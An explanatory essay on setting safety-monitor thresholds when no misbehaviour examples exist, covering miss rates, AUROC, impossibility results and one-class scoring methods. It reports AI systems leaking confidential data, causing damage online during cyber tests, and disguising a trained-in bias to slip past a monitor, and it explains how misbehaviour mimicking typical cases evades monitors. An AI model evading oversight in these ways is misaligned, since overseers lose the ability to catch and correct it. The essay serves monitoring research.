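# Setting thresholds for AI safety monitors without examples of misbehaviour

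## What a monitor's threshold decides, and what a miss rate measures

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system for behaviour its operators do not want. It reads what users send to the system, what the system writes back, the actions it takes, or the numbers inside the model while it works, and gives each case a suspicion score. When the score passes a fixed cut-off, called the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Some monitors then block the response, and others pass it to a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how AI companies monitor the agents that do their internal work. After the agents have acted, a separate model reads transcripts of what they did and flags some for human reviewers to judge.

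Misbehaviour, throughout, means whatever a given monitor exists to catch: deception, a harmful request, a failed robot task.

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms on acceptable work but lets more misbehaviour through. With many labelled examples of both, operators could try each candidate threshold, count both kinds of error, and choose a tolerable trade-off. But they often have plenty of acceptable examples and few or no examples of misbehaviour, so they can count false alarms but not misses.

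### A monitor fitted to safe responses

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation, which will serve as a running example. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. When the model finishes a response, the monitor takes the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) and feeds them to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites them as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. For some of the models, about 4,000 numbers become about 16,000, of which around 100 are non-zero. Each entry corresponds roughly to one concept.

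Chen and colleagues drew on a pool of about 206,000 safe examples per model. They sorted the rewritten lists into 50 to 200 clusters and, in the simpler of their two versions, kept only the entries that are most often active. To score a new response, the monitor finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the response's differences from that centre across the kept entries. A response far from every cluster gets a high score, and the monitor labels it "unsafe" if the score is above the threshold.

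The score in this recipe measures how unfamiliar a response is. The recipe uses no unsafe examples and does not look for harm, so it relies on harmful responses being unfamiliar.

Some notation. Write P0 for the distribution of acceptable cases and P1 for the distribution of misbehaviour. The operator has a sample from P0; P1 is unknown. For a given threshold:

- the false-alarm rate, a, is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags;
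- the miss rate, b, is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor does not flag.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes the same two fractions on a benchmark of 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign answer to the same task.

A monitor's false alarm rate and miss rate both depend on its threshold and on the distribution of the data used to measure them. For example, Chen and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of held-out safe responses, then tried the simpler monitor on two harmless datasets of a kind absent from the fitting data. The threshold was the same, but because the data had changed, the false alarm rate was between 12% and 92%, depending on the language model.

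The miss rate is just as sensitive to what counts as misbehaviour. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent of each the same. He set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones, so b was 1% or 60% depending only on how the requests were worded. OpenAI reports that its internal monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The miss rate would then be measured on a P1 that contains only obvious misbehaviour.

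### Why examples of misbehaviour are often missing

Often the event is just rare. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on the new model, Anthropic wrote that its automated monitoring had found the model and its earlier versions occasionally putting confidential information on externally accessible web pages to share it with colleagues inside the company. The monitoring detected this in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or 2 in a million, though it may have missed some cases. Even so, at anything like that rate an operator would have to read an enormous amount of traffic to gather a few dozen examples.

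The same monitoring found no examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), overtly malicious actions or long-horizon strategic deception. These behaviours may not have happened yet, or the monitoring may have missed them. They are the ones that worry safety researchers most, and a monitor for them has to work the first time.

Misbehaviour can also take a form nobody thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* on OpenAI's alignment blog, writes that some failures arise only once models meet the full range of real use. When Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, they found specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how a task is graded, the hardest category to collect, because it is hard to guess in advance which loopholes a model will find.

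Sometimes researchers have transcripts but can't tell whether they show deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to get some outcome. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have learned a reflex that training happened to reward. The transcript alone can't settle which, because labelling the model "deceptive" is a claim about its beliefs and goals. Yang and colleagues faced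 a milder version of this problem with gaming, which is often hard to distinguish from incompetence. They kept a case only when two experts agreed on it, and they built the test situations so that agreement was possible. This makes the labels more reliable but the sample less like the cases that occur unprompted.

### Which class is "positive"

Papers that bear on this problem differ on which class they call positive, and the difference can reverse the meaning of a guarantee. Yang and colleagues call misbehaviour the positive class, as do Chen and colleagues. In *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is much rarer than the other, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) call the rare class negative (class 0) and the common class positive (class 1). On that convention, a "positive example" for a safety monitor would be an acceptable one, and a type I error, which they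 define as mistaking class 0 for class 1, would be a miss. In their medical example, the doctor makes a type I error by sending a sick patient home. They warn that medical papers may use "positive" the other way round.

A theorem that keeps type I error below 5% may limit either false alarms or misses, depending on its definitions. From here on, misbehaviour is the positive class. A false alarm is a false positive, or type I error, and its rate is a. A miss is a false negative, or type II error, and its rate is b. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is 1 − b.

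### Three quantities that pass for one another

Suppose an operator runs a monitor over 1,000,000 transcripts, and the prevalence p, the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, is 1 in 100,000. The monitor's false-alarm rate a is 1% and its miss rate b is 40%.

Ten of the million transcripts are bad. The monitor flags six of them and misses four. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer would read roughly 1,700 flagged transcripts for each real case found.

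"How much does it miss?" now has at least three answers.

| Quantity | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | b | 40% |
| Undetected misbehaviour per case | p × b | 4 in a million |
| Share of unflagged cases that are bad | pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)) | about 4.04 in a million |

The last two are nearly equal because almost all the traffic is acceptable and almost all of it goes unflagged. They differ more when misbehaviour is common. On a test set that is half misbehaviour, 20% of all cases would be misbehaviour that the same monitor missed, while 29% of the unflagged cases would be misbehaviour.

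In practice, the confusion that matters is between b and either of the other two. An operator could truthfully report that 99.9996% of the transcripts the monitor passed were fine, but with the monitor switched off the figure would still be 99.999%. It is high mainly because p is low, and p can change. If a new model misbehaves a hundred times as often in the same ways, the four missed transcripts become 400 while b stays at 40%. The miss rate describes what the monitor contributes. Someone estimating harm needs the number of bad cases that get through, which is the undetected rate per case multiplied by the volume of traffic.

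Alarms can outnumber real cases this heavily in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a search of its transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and done damage there. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first-stage scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe, so the scan had flagged more than two million transcripts per incident.

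The episode also revealed a kind of miss that b does not count. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. No threshold can catch a transcript that never gets a score. If a monitor covers 90% of traffic and flags 60% of the misbehaviour in it, then 46% of all misbehaviour goes unflagged, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the uncovered traffic. Later stages can lose cases too. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human. Anyone quoting a miss rate should therefore say which stage it describes.

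### The usual metrics, and what each one needs

Papers on monitors mostly report one of three figures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable case, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls, so AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. A monitor could have an AUROC of 0.95 and still catch nothing at a 5% false-alarm rate, if its recall were zero up to that rate and 100% beyond it.

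Real monitors are less extreme, but two with similar AUROCs can still catch very different shares of unsafe responses. On the model LLaMA3-8B, the running example has an AUROC of 0.937, and a comparison classifier that Chen and colleagues trained with unsafe examples has 0.972. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first catches 46% of the unsafe responses and the second catches 90%. AUROC can even rank monitors in the wrong order for a given use. On another model, Ministral-8B, an older method called the one-class support vector machine has a lower AUROC than the running example (0.829 against 0.914) but slightly higher recall at 5% false alarms (69% against 68%).

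Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is usually the more useful figure for setting a threshold. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, uses acceptable data to place the threshold, and then measures the share of misbehaviour that scores above it. Every problem with P1 also applies to recall. In Karne's tests, a simple classifier on the target model's activations had an AUROC of 0.91 on the indirectly worded requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 67% of the requests the model would have refused anyway and 21% of those the model went on to answer.

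False alarms at 95% recall is the share of acceptable cases that a monitor flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the misbehaviour.

All three figures require examples of misbehaviour to compute. For recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the threshold comes from acceptable data alone, so an operator with no examples of misbehaviour can deploy at that setting but won't know the recall. For false alarms at 95% recall, even placing the threshold requires examples of misbehaviour, so an operator without them cannot reproduce the setting. When a paper describes a monitor as needing no unsafe data, that refers to fitting the monitor. Chen and colleagues still used three collections of unsafe material, covering harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks, to find out how well their monitor worked.

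None of the three figures depends on p, so they still apply when p changes, but they don't show how far false alarms outnumber real ones. Feng and colleagues note that the curve behind AUROC can look overly optimistic when one class is rare. A common alternative is precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision is 0.06% in the worked example, but computing it also requires p.

### Four data situations

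What anyone can say about b depends on what they have besides acceptable examples.

1. Acceptable data only. This is enough to fit a score and to hold a near a chosen level, but it puts no limit on b.
2. Acceptable data plus an assumption about misbehaviour, for instance that it differs from acceptable behaviour by at least some stated amount. A bound on b can follow, and it is as good as the assumption.
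3. Deployment traffic as well. It may be unlabelled, so that any misbehaviour sits in it unmarked, or people may audit a sample of what the monitor let through. Real traffic carries information about real misbehaviour, if there is enough of it to find.
4. Stand-ins, meaning made or borrowed examples of misbehaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their internal monitors this way, with synthetic transcripts of the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. This yields an actual number for b, but for the stand-ins. As GovAI says, the number is informative about real attacks only if the synthetic ones resemble them.

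## Why acceptable data alone cannot bound the miss rate

With enough acceptable cases, an operator can measure the false-alarm rate a as precisely as they like. But those cases cannot give an upper bound on the miss rate b, no matter how many there are or how the operator analyses them.

### Two companies with the same acceptable data

Suppose two companies run the same monitor on AI agents, and acceptable work at both follows the same distribution, P0. At the first company, misbehaving agents delete files that nobody asked them to touch. Their transcripts look nothing like ordinary work, and the monitor flags every one. At the second, misbehaving agents slip a small flaw into otherwise normal code. Those transcripts look ordinary, and the monitor flags none. So b is 0 at the first company and 1 at the second.

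Each company studies 10,000 acceptable transcripts drawn from P0, so any difference between the two samples is due to chance. The average score, the spread of the scores and the threshold have the same distribution at both companies, and so does any estimate of b computed from them. Any single value given as the estimate for both companies is wrong by at least 50 percentage points at one of them.

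Acceptable transcripts cannot give an informative upper limit on b either. Suppose a formula takes acceptable transcripts and returns an upper limit on b that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever P1 is. At the second company b is 1, so the formula must return 1, which rules out no miss rate, at least 95% of the time. Its inputs have the same distribution at the first company, so it must return 1 just as often there, even though b is 0.

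Collecting more transcripts doesn't help, because the companies would still share P0 even if both knew it exactly. Starting from a prior belief about b doesn't help either. If that belief treats misbehaviour as unrelated to acceptable behaviour, acceptable data don't change it. If it links the two, any resulting bound depends on that link, which is an assumption about P1.

### A floor under the miss rate

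Acceptable data can't give an upper bound on b, but b has a lower bound that depends on how much P0 and P1 overlap. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

One such event is "the monitor does not flag this case". P0 gives it probability 1 − a, and P1 gives it probability b. The difference between those two numbers can't exceed TV, so 1 − a − b ≤ TV(P0, P1). Rearranged:

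b ≥ 1 − a − TV(P0, P1)

This holds for every monitor, including one that flips coins. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gives:

| TV(P0, P1) | Lowest possible b |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 or more | 0% |

When TV is 1, as in the last row, some rule separates misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour perfectly, but the operator's monitor may use a different rule and miss all of the misbehaviour.

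P0 and P1 are distributions over whatever the monitor reads. If it reads only the last token's activations, they are distributions over those activations. Discarding information can shrink the distance between P0 and P1 but never increase it, so a monitor that reads less may have a higher floor.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV from measured error rates, since TV must be at least 1 − a − b. On LLaMA3-8B, the comparison classifier that Chen and colleagues trained with unsafe examples caught 90% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate. Ignoring sampling error, the TV between safe and unsafe responses in that test was therefore at least 0.85, and the lowest achievable miss rate at 5% false alarms was at most 10%. Their monitor fitted to safe responses alone missed 54%. Overlap can explain at most 10 percentage points of that, so most of the misses came from the choice of score.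 However, calculating the 0.85 required unsafe examples.

### Why random flagging gives the best guarantee

If P1 can be any distribution, it can be the same as P0, in which case TV is 0 and the miss rate b is at least 1 − a. A monitor that flags 1% of cases at random, without reading them, achieves this bound. It flags 1% of acceptable cases and 1% of misbehaviour, so b is 99% whatever P1 is. When P1 is unrestricted, no monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can guarantee a lower miss rate.

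An ordinary monitor guarantees even less than the random one. Its fixed threshold divides all possible cases into those it flags and those it accepts. If all the misbehaviour is among the cases it accepts, b is 100%.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson, in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006), derive both figures from a game between a learner, who builds the monitor, and an adversary, who chooses P1. They assume the learner knows P0 exactly, which favours the learner. The learner assigns each possible case i a probability r(i) of being flagged, and the average of r over P0 may not exceed a. The adversary sees r and puts all the misbehaviour on the case with the smallest r. The smallest value can't exceed the average, so the monitor catches at most a fraction a of the misbehaviour. If the learner must either flag or accept each case without randomness, the smallest r is 0 and the monitor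 catches nothing.

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010), a longer version of the work, compares the learner to an investor whose budget is the false-alarm allowance. Each case is an asset whose cost is its probability under P0 and whose eventual selling price is its probability under P1. An investor who knew the selling prices would buy the assets with the best ratio of selling price to cost until the money ran out, which is how one sets a monitor when both distributions are known. But this investor has to buy before the adversary sets the selling prices, so the only safe plan is to buy the same fraction of every asset, which returns exactly the money spent. In monitoring, this means flagging cases at random.

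Most methods for this problem instead flag whatever is rare under P0. El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification for this in the literature. They proved that it is the best deterministic strategy in the worst case if, roughly, an adversary who can favour a common case can also favour a rarer one. The result still holds for an adversary with no restrictions, but it gives no reason to prefer this strategy to any other deterministic rule, since they all then have a worst-case miss rate of 100%.

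Flagging the rarest cases can also be a mistake. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, three possible events have probabilities 6%, 9% and 85% under P0, and the false-alarm limit is 10%, so the learner can flag the first event or the second but not both. If the adversary's probabilities are 1%, 2% and 97%, flagging the first event catches 1% of the attacks and flagging the second catches 2%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson are thinking of intruders who might watch legitimate users and then copy what they do most often. Such an intruder's behaviour could be more typical than that of the real users, and a monitor for rare events would miss it every time.

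They then study an adversary who must keep P1 at least some minimum distance from P0. This kind of restriction can restore a bound on b.

### Misbehaviour that differs from acceptable behaviour and still gets through

If P1 equals P0, nobody can distinguish misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour. The argument does not depend on this extreme case, because a monitor can do just as badly on misbehaviour that looks quite different from acceptable behaviour.

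Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, study how to detect whether a single input comes from a distribution other than the one behind the training data. They prove that for any score that loses some information, so that different inputs can share a score, there are distributions other than P0 on which the detector does no better than chance, flagging their inputs exactly as often as it flags acceptable data. The proof moves probability among inputs with equal scores, which changes the distribution of the inputs without changing the distribution of the scores.

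Their illustration uses points on a plane. Acceptable points follow a standard normal distribution in both coordinates, forming a round cloud centred on the origin. The score measures how improbable a point is under that distribution, which depends only on its distance from the origin. Now take two other distributions:

- For the first, reflect every point in the upper-left or lower-right quarter across the horizontal axis, so that all points end up in the other two quarters.
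- For the second, move every point onto the diagonal line, keeping its distance from the origin.

Neither change affects any point's distance from the origin, so a monitor based on this distance with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 1% of the points in each case and misses 99%. The total variation distances are 0.5 and 1, so the floors on b are 49% and 0%. In the second case, a monitor that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch everything with no false alarms. But someone would have to know to check for equality, and that monitor would miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

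Performance on held-out acceptable data does not show where these blind spots are. Generative models learn what their training data look like, and many can assign a probability to any new input. Flagging improbable inputs can still miss unfamiliar ones. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Some researchers concluded that such pictures really are probable under the true distribution, and that detectors should look for atypical inputs instead of improbable ones. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models are slightly wrong in a small region, and they show how slight the error can be.

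Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely acceptable inputs and 100 unacceptable ones. A model spreads a ten-thousandth of its total probability evenly over the unacceptable inputs and the rest evenly over the acceptable ones. Each unacceptable input is then slightly more probable than any acceptable one, so a monitor that flags improbable inputs ranks every acceptable input as more suspicious than every unacceptable one. Yet the model's average negative log-likelihood on held-out acceptable data is 13.8156 nats, compared with 13.8155 for a model that gives the unacceptable inputs no probability.

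A better model of acceptable data can make a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image generator as the true source of acceptable data, so that they knew P0 exactly. They briefly trained a second generator on 40,000 samples from the first, then used each to detect photographs of celebrities' faces. The exact model had an AUROC of 0.96, and the poor copy had 0.98. This can happen only when the distributions of acceptable and unacceptable data overlap. If they don't overlap, the exact model is a perfect detector because it gives every unacceptable input a probability of zero.

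### Learning where acceptable behaviour ends

An operator who knew P0 exactly, and knew that misbehaviour never overlapped with it, could flag everything P0 cannot produce and make no errors. In practice the operator has only a sample and must infer from it what P0 can produce. Learning theorists study whether a large enough sample makes this possible.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a framework known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In their version, an algorithm sees only acceptable examples and picks a rule from some collection of available rules. The problem is learnable if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule. It must do so at a rate that holds for every pair of P0 and P1 under consideration. Error here means a weighted average of false alarms and misses.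 (Their setting also covers sorting acceptable inputs into several classes. A monitor corresponds to the case with one class.)

They first give a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. For a monitor, it amounts to this: for every weight w from 0 up to 1,

smallest value of [(1 − w)a + wb] = (1 − w) × [smallest a] + w × [smallest b]

The left-hand side uses one rule for both errors, while the right-hand side can use a different rule to minimise each. A monitor that never flags has a = 0, and one that always flags has b = 0, so if both are available, the right-hand side is zero. The condition then requires rules that bring both errors as close to zero as one likes. This is impossible when the distributions overlap, because a + b is at least 1 − TV. Therefore, no algorithm can learn the problem over all pairs of distributions, unless every available rule flags the same cases.

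Excluding overlap is not enough to rescue the result. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs if three things are true of the available rules:

- for every possible input, at least one rule flags it;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept;
- the collection has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way.

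Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where there are labelled examples of both classes. It isn't enough when all the examples are acceptable. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, but they also find cases where learning is possible, such as when the images to be detected differ clearly from the acceptable ones in content and style.

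Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask how much of this pessimism comes from the definition. They distinguish two kinds of guarantee:

- Under uniform learnability, one can state in advance how many acceptable examples will be enough for a given accuracy and confidence, whichever pair of distributions turns out to be the real one.
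- Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm collects examples until it decides to stop. It is certain to stop eventually, and its answer is then as accurate as required with the required confidence. Nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

A monitor could flag every output that does not appear among its acceptable examples. If misbehaviour never overlaps with acceptable behaviour, this rule misses nothing. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that the next acceptable output is new. With a million equally likely acceptable outputs, that chance falls to 1% after about 4.6 million examples, and with ten million, after about 46 million. An operator who doesn't know the number of possible acceptable outputs can't choose a sample size in advance, but can keep collecting examples until new outputs become rare.

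With free text or activations, almost every case is new, so the rule would keep flagging nearly everything. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no better rule solves this in general. When inputs are lists of real numbers and the only assumption is that P0 and P1 don't overlap, the problem is not learnable even in the non-uniform sense, whatever rules are available. Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. An algorithm can catch misbehaviour under all of them only by raising too many false alarms, and if it flags fewer cases, it will miss misbehaviour under some of them.

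They also show that, for any method, there is some non-overlapping pair on which the expected share of wrong decisions is at least p(1 − p), or arbitrarily close to that, where p is the prevalence of misbehaviour. A monitor that never flags anything is wrong with probability p. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, these figures differ by one part in 100,000, so no method can guarantee a noticeably lower overall error than having no monitor.

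Further assumptions change the picture:

| Assumption about P0 and P1 | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if acceptable cases fit in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a density that changes smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if acceptable cases fit in a region of known size |
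| They don't overlap, and acceptable cases fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) with a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

The second row assumes that misbehaviour is always more than some distance t from any acceptable case. The monitor can then accept everything within t of an acceptable example and flag the rest. It never misses misbehaviour, and its false-alarm rate falls as the examples cover more of the acceptable region.

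A non-uniform guarantee is hard to use for someone with 10,000 acceptable transcripts and no way to get more. They can't tell beforehand whether 10,000 will be enough or the procedure would need ten billion. They can find out afterwards that the sample was too small, because the monitor will flag too many fresh acceptable cases. Suppose it flags 30% of them. Raising the threshold to meet a false-alarm target voids the guarantee on misses, because the monitor then accepts cases farther than t from any example, which the assumption doesn't cover.

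The number of examples needed for a uniform guarantee can be calculated, but it can be far too large to collect. Suppose acceptable cases fill a ball of radius 2t evenly. Covering it with balls of radius t, each centred on an example, takes at least 2^d examples in d dimensions. That is about a million when d is 20, and more than 10^1,200 when d is 4,000, roughly the number of activations that Chen and colleagues' monitor takes in. Real activations probably occupy a far smaller part of the space, which would reduce the number, but an operator would have to know how much smaller.

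### Detecting falsehoods from true statements alone

In related work, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a detector that learns only from true statements can ever determine whether a language model hallucinates, that is, produces fluent but false statements. Their framework uses no probabilities and sets no limit on data or computing power.

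In the paper's example, statements are whole numbers, and the candidates for the set of true statements are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose the true statements are the multiples of 2. The detector receives even numbers one at a time, in any order, and every even number eventually appears. It can check whether a number belongs to a given candidate set, and whether the model could output it. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, since all of them are even, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. After each new number, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, even if it never confirms that it has reached that point.

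Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for a list of candidates exactly when a learner that sees the same examples could identify the true set in the limit. This means that the learner eventually names the true set and never changes its answer after that.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. Once the learner has settled on the right set, the detector can check the model's possible outputs against it one by one and find any that are false.

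The other direction uses a working detector to identify the true set. The method treats each candidate set as a model and picks the first one that contains every example so far and that the detector does not flag as hallucinating. In the example, seeing the number 2 rules out the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4. No example can rule out the multiples of 1, because they include every whole number. But a model that output all of them would hallucinate, and the detector eventually flags this, which leaves the multiples of 2.

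Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly remark that no detector exists for this list of candidates. The smallest number shown will eventually be 2 and stay at 2, so a learner can name the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. The theorem is unaffected, and a small change to the example makes detection impossible.

Suppose the candidates for the true set are all the even numbers and, for every n, the first n even numbers. The model outputs the multiples of 4, so it never hallucinates if the true set is all the even numbers, but does if the true set is finite. We show the detector the number 2 repeatedly until it flags the model as hallucinating, which it must eventually do because the true set may contain only 2. We then show it 4 until it flags the model again, then 6, and so on forever. Every even number appears, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector flags it infinitely often.

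Most lists of candidates are like this one. In 1980, Dana Angluin gave the exact condition for identification in the limit, and few lists meet it.

Detecting hallucinations becomes possible for every countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) once the detector also sees errors labelled as errors. Suppose every possible statement eventually appears, labelled true or false. The detector can then report a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model can output. Such a statement will eventually appear if the model hallucinates, and never will if it doesn't. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found the same contrast for producing text. For most lists, a large class of models can't learn from true statements alone to produce all the true statements and no false ones, but with labelled errors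 this becomes possible for every countable list.

These results apply less directly to monitors than the two-company argument does. The detector classifies a whole model, and one false statement among billions is enough for the model to count as hallucinating. That is a far stricter test than measuring the share of misbehaviour a monitor misses. The positive result also relies on the strong assumption that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need in practice.

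### If this is impossible, why do detectors work?

Detectors fitted only to acceptable data often do well on benchmarks. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee that covers every P1 but still allow a monitor to do very well on a particular P1.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks have convenient properties and contain examples closer to average cases than to worst cases. Many popular benchmarks do have a clear separation between acceptable and unacceptable inputs, and assuming this kind of separation makes detection learnable.

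A detector that works on one kind of input may not work on another. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* criticises a popular family of detectors that reuse the features or the uncertainty of a classifier trained on acceptable classes. For instance, a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two. A detector built on that classifier could pass a test on blurred pets and still fail on aeroplanes.

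Even within one kind of misbehaviour, a monitor that scores well on some examples may miss others. In Karne's tests, rewording harmful requests was enough to get many of them past a monitor, although no adversary was searching for the wordings most likely to evade it.

Still, the adversary in the theorems is stronger than most real sources of misbehaviour. An agent that gets stuck in a loop and deletes its own work isn't trying to make its transcript look typical, so flagging unusual transcripts is a sensible precaution against such accidents.

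The bet is worse when something selects for misbehaviour that the monitor passes. An intruder who studies normal users does this deliberately, but training can also do it unintentionally. In Smith and colleagues' loan example, training against a monitor moved the bias into the tone of the summaries, where the monitor did not catch it. Such training can push P1 towards cases the monitor accepts, so b can rise towards 100% while the false-alarm rate on acceptable data stays the same.

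## Choosing a score from acceptable data

A monitor must score cases before anyone can set a threshold. When the only examples are acceptable ones, almost every method scores a case by how unlike them it is. The methods measure this in different ways, so they miss different kinds of misbehaviour.

### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

One-class methods fit a model to acceptable data only and flag cases that fall outside it. Each case is represented as a list of numbers, such as a language model's activations.

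One natural score is the distance from the average acceptable case. But acceptable data usually vary far more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If m is the mean of the acceptable cases and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the distance of a case x is

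√((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Suppose a monitor records the length of each transcript and the number of files edited, both in standard deviations from their means, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in acceptable work. A transcript two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. A transcript two above on length and two below on edits has a distance of about 8.9. Both have the same ordinary distance from the mean, but Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) scored 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts by their distance from the mean safe text. The AUROC was 0.733 with ordinary distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

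A single mean works poorly if acceptable work comes in several kinds. A case halfway between coding transcripts and travel questions may be close to the overall mean but resemble neither. A Gaussian mixture handles this by fitting several bell-shaped distributions to the acceptable data. A case's score is the negative logarithm of its density under the mixture.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a new case to its K-th closest acceptable example. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (Root, Saligrama and Qian, 2018) ranks this distance by computing the share of acceptable examples that are at least as far from their own K-th neighbour. If only 30 of 10,000 examples are at least that isolated, the share is 0.3%, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit flags the case. Another nearest-neighbour method, the local outlier factor, compares the density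 of examples around a case with the density around its neighbours, so that a rare but legitimate kind of work doesn't look suspicious merely because it has few examples.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary directly. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two cases, and scores a new case by a weighted sum of its similarities to some of the acceptable examples. Training chooses the weights w and a cut-off ρ by minimising

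½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ

where n is the number of examples and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the cut-off. The parameter ν limits the share of training examples that can end up outside the boundary. According to Root and colleagues, it is generally hard to translate such settings into a precise false-alarm rate.

Another score is reconstruction error. A network learns to compress and rebuild acceptable cases, and the score is the difference between a case and its rebuilt version. The more elaborate of Chen and colleagues' two monitors uses this score, with a slightly different network for each cluster of safe responses.

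Anomaly detectors often do well on cases with thousands of features, even with fairly few examples, though in theory all of these methods ought to struggle. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues note in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* that even in moderately many dimensions every point is far from every other, so in a sense everything is an outlier. The number of examples needed to estimate a density also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that many successful detectors do not really estimate a density. These detectors check whether a case matches a pattern that acceptable data rarely match, and the frequency of a pattern is easy to estimate. For a finite collection of patterns, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

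Someone still has to choose the patterns, and Siddiqui and colleagues write that this choice largely controls which types of anomaly a detector finds. For example, a security monitor whose patterns describe which files a process opens can detect that a process has read a password file for the first time, but not that it has sent a familiar file to an unfamiliar address.

### The smallest region that holds the acceptable cases

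For any false-alarm rate a, countless regions hold a share 1 − a of the acceptable cases, and a monitor could accept any one of them and flag the rest. The usual choice is the smallest, the minimum-volume set. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define it as the region G that solves

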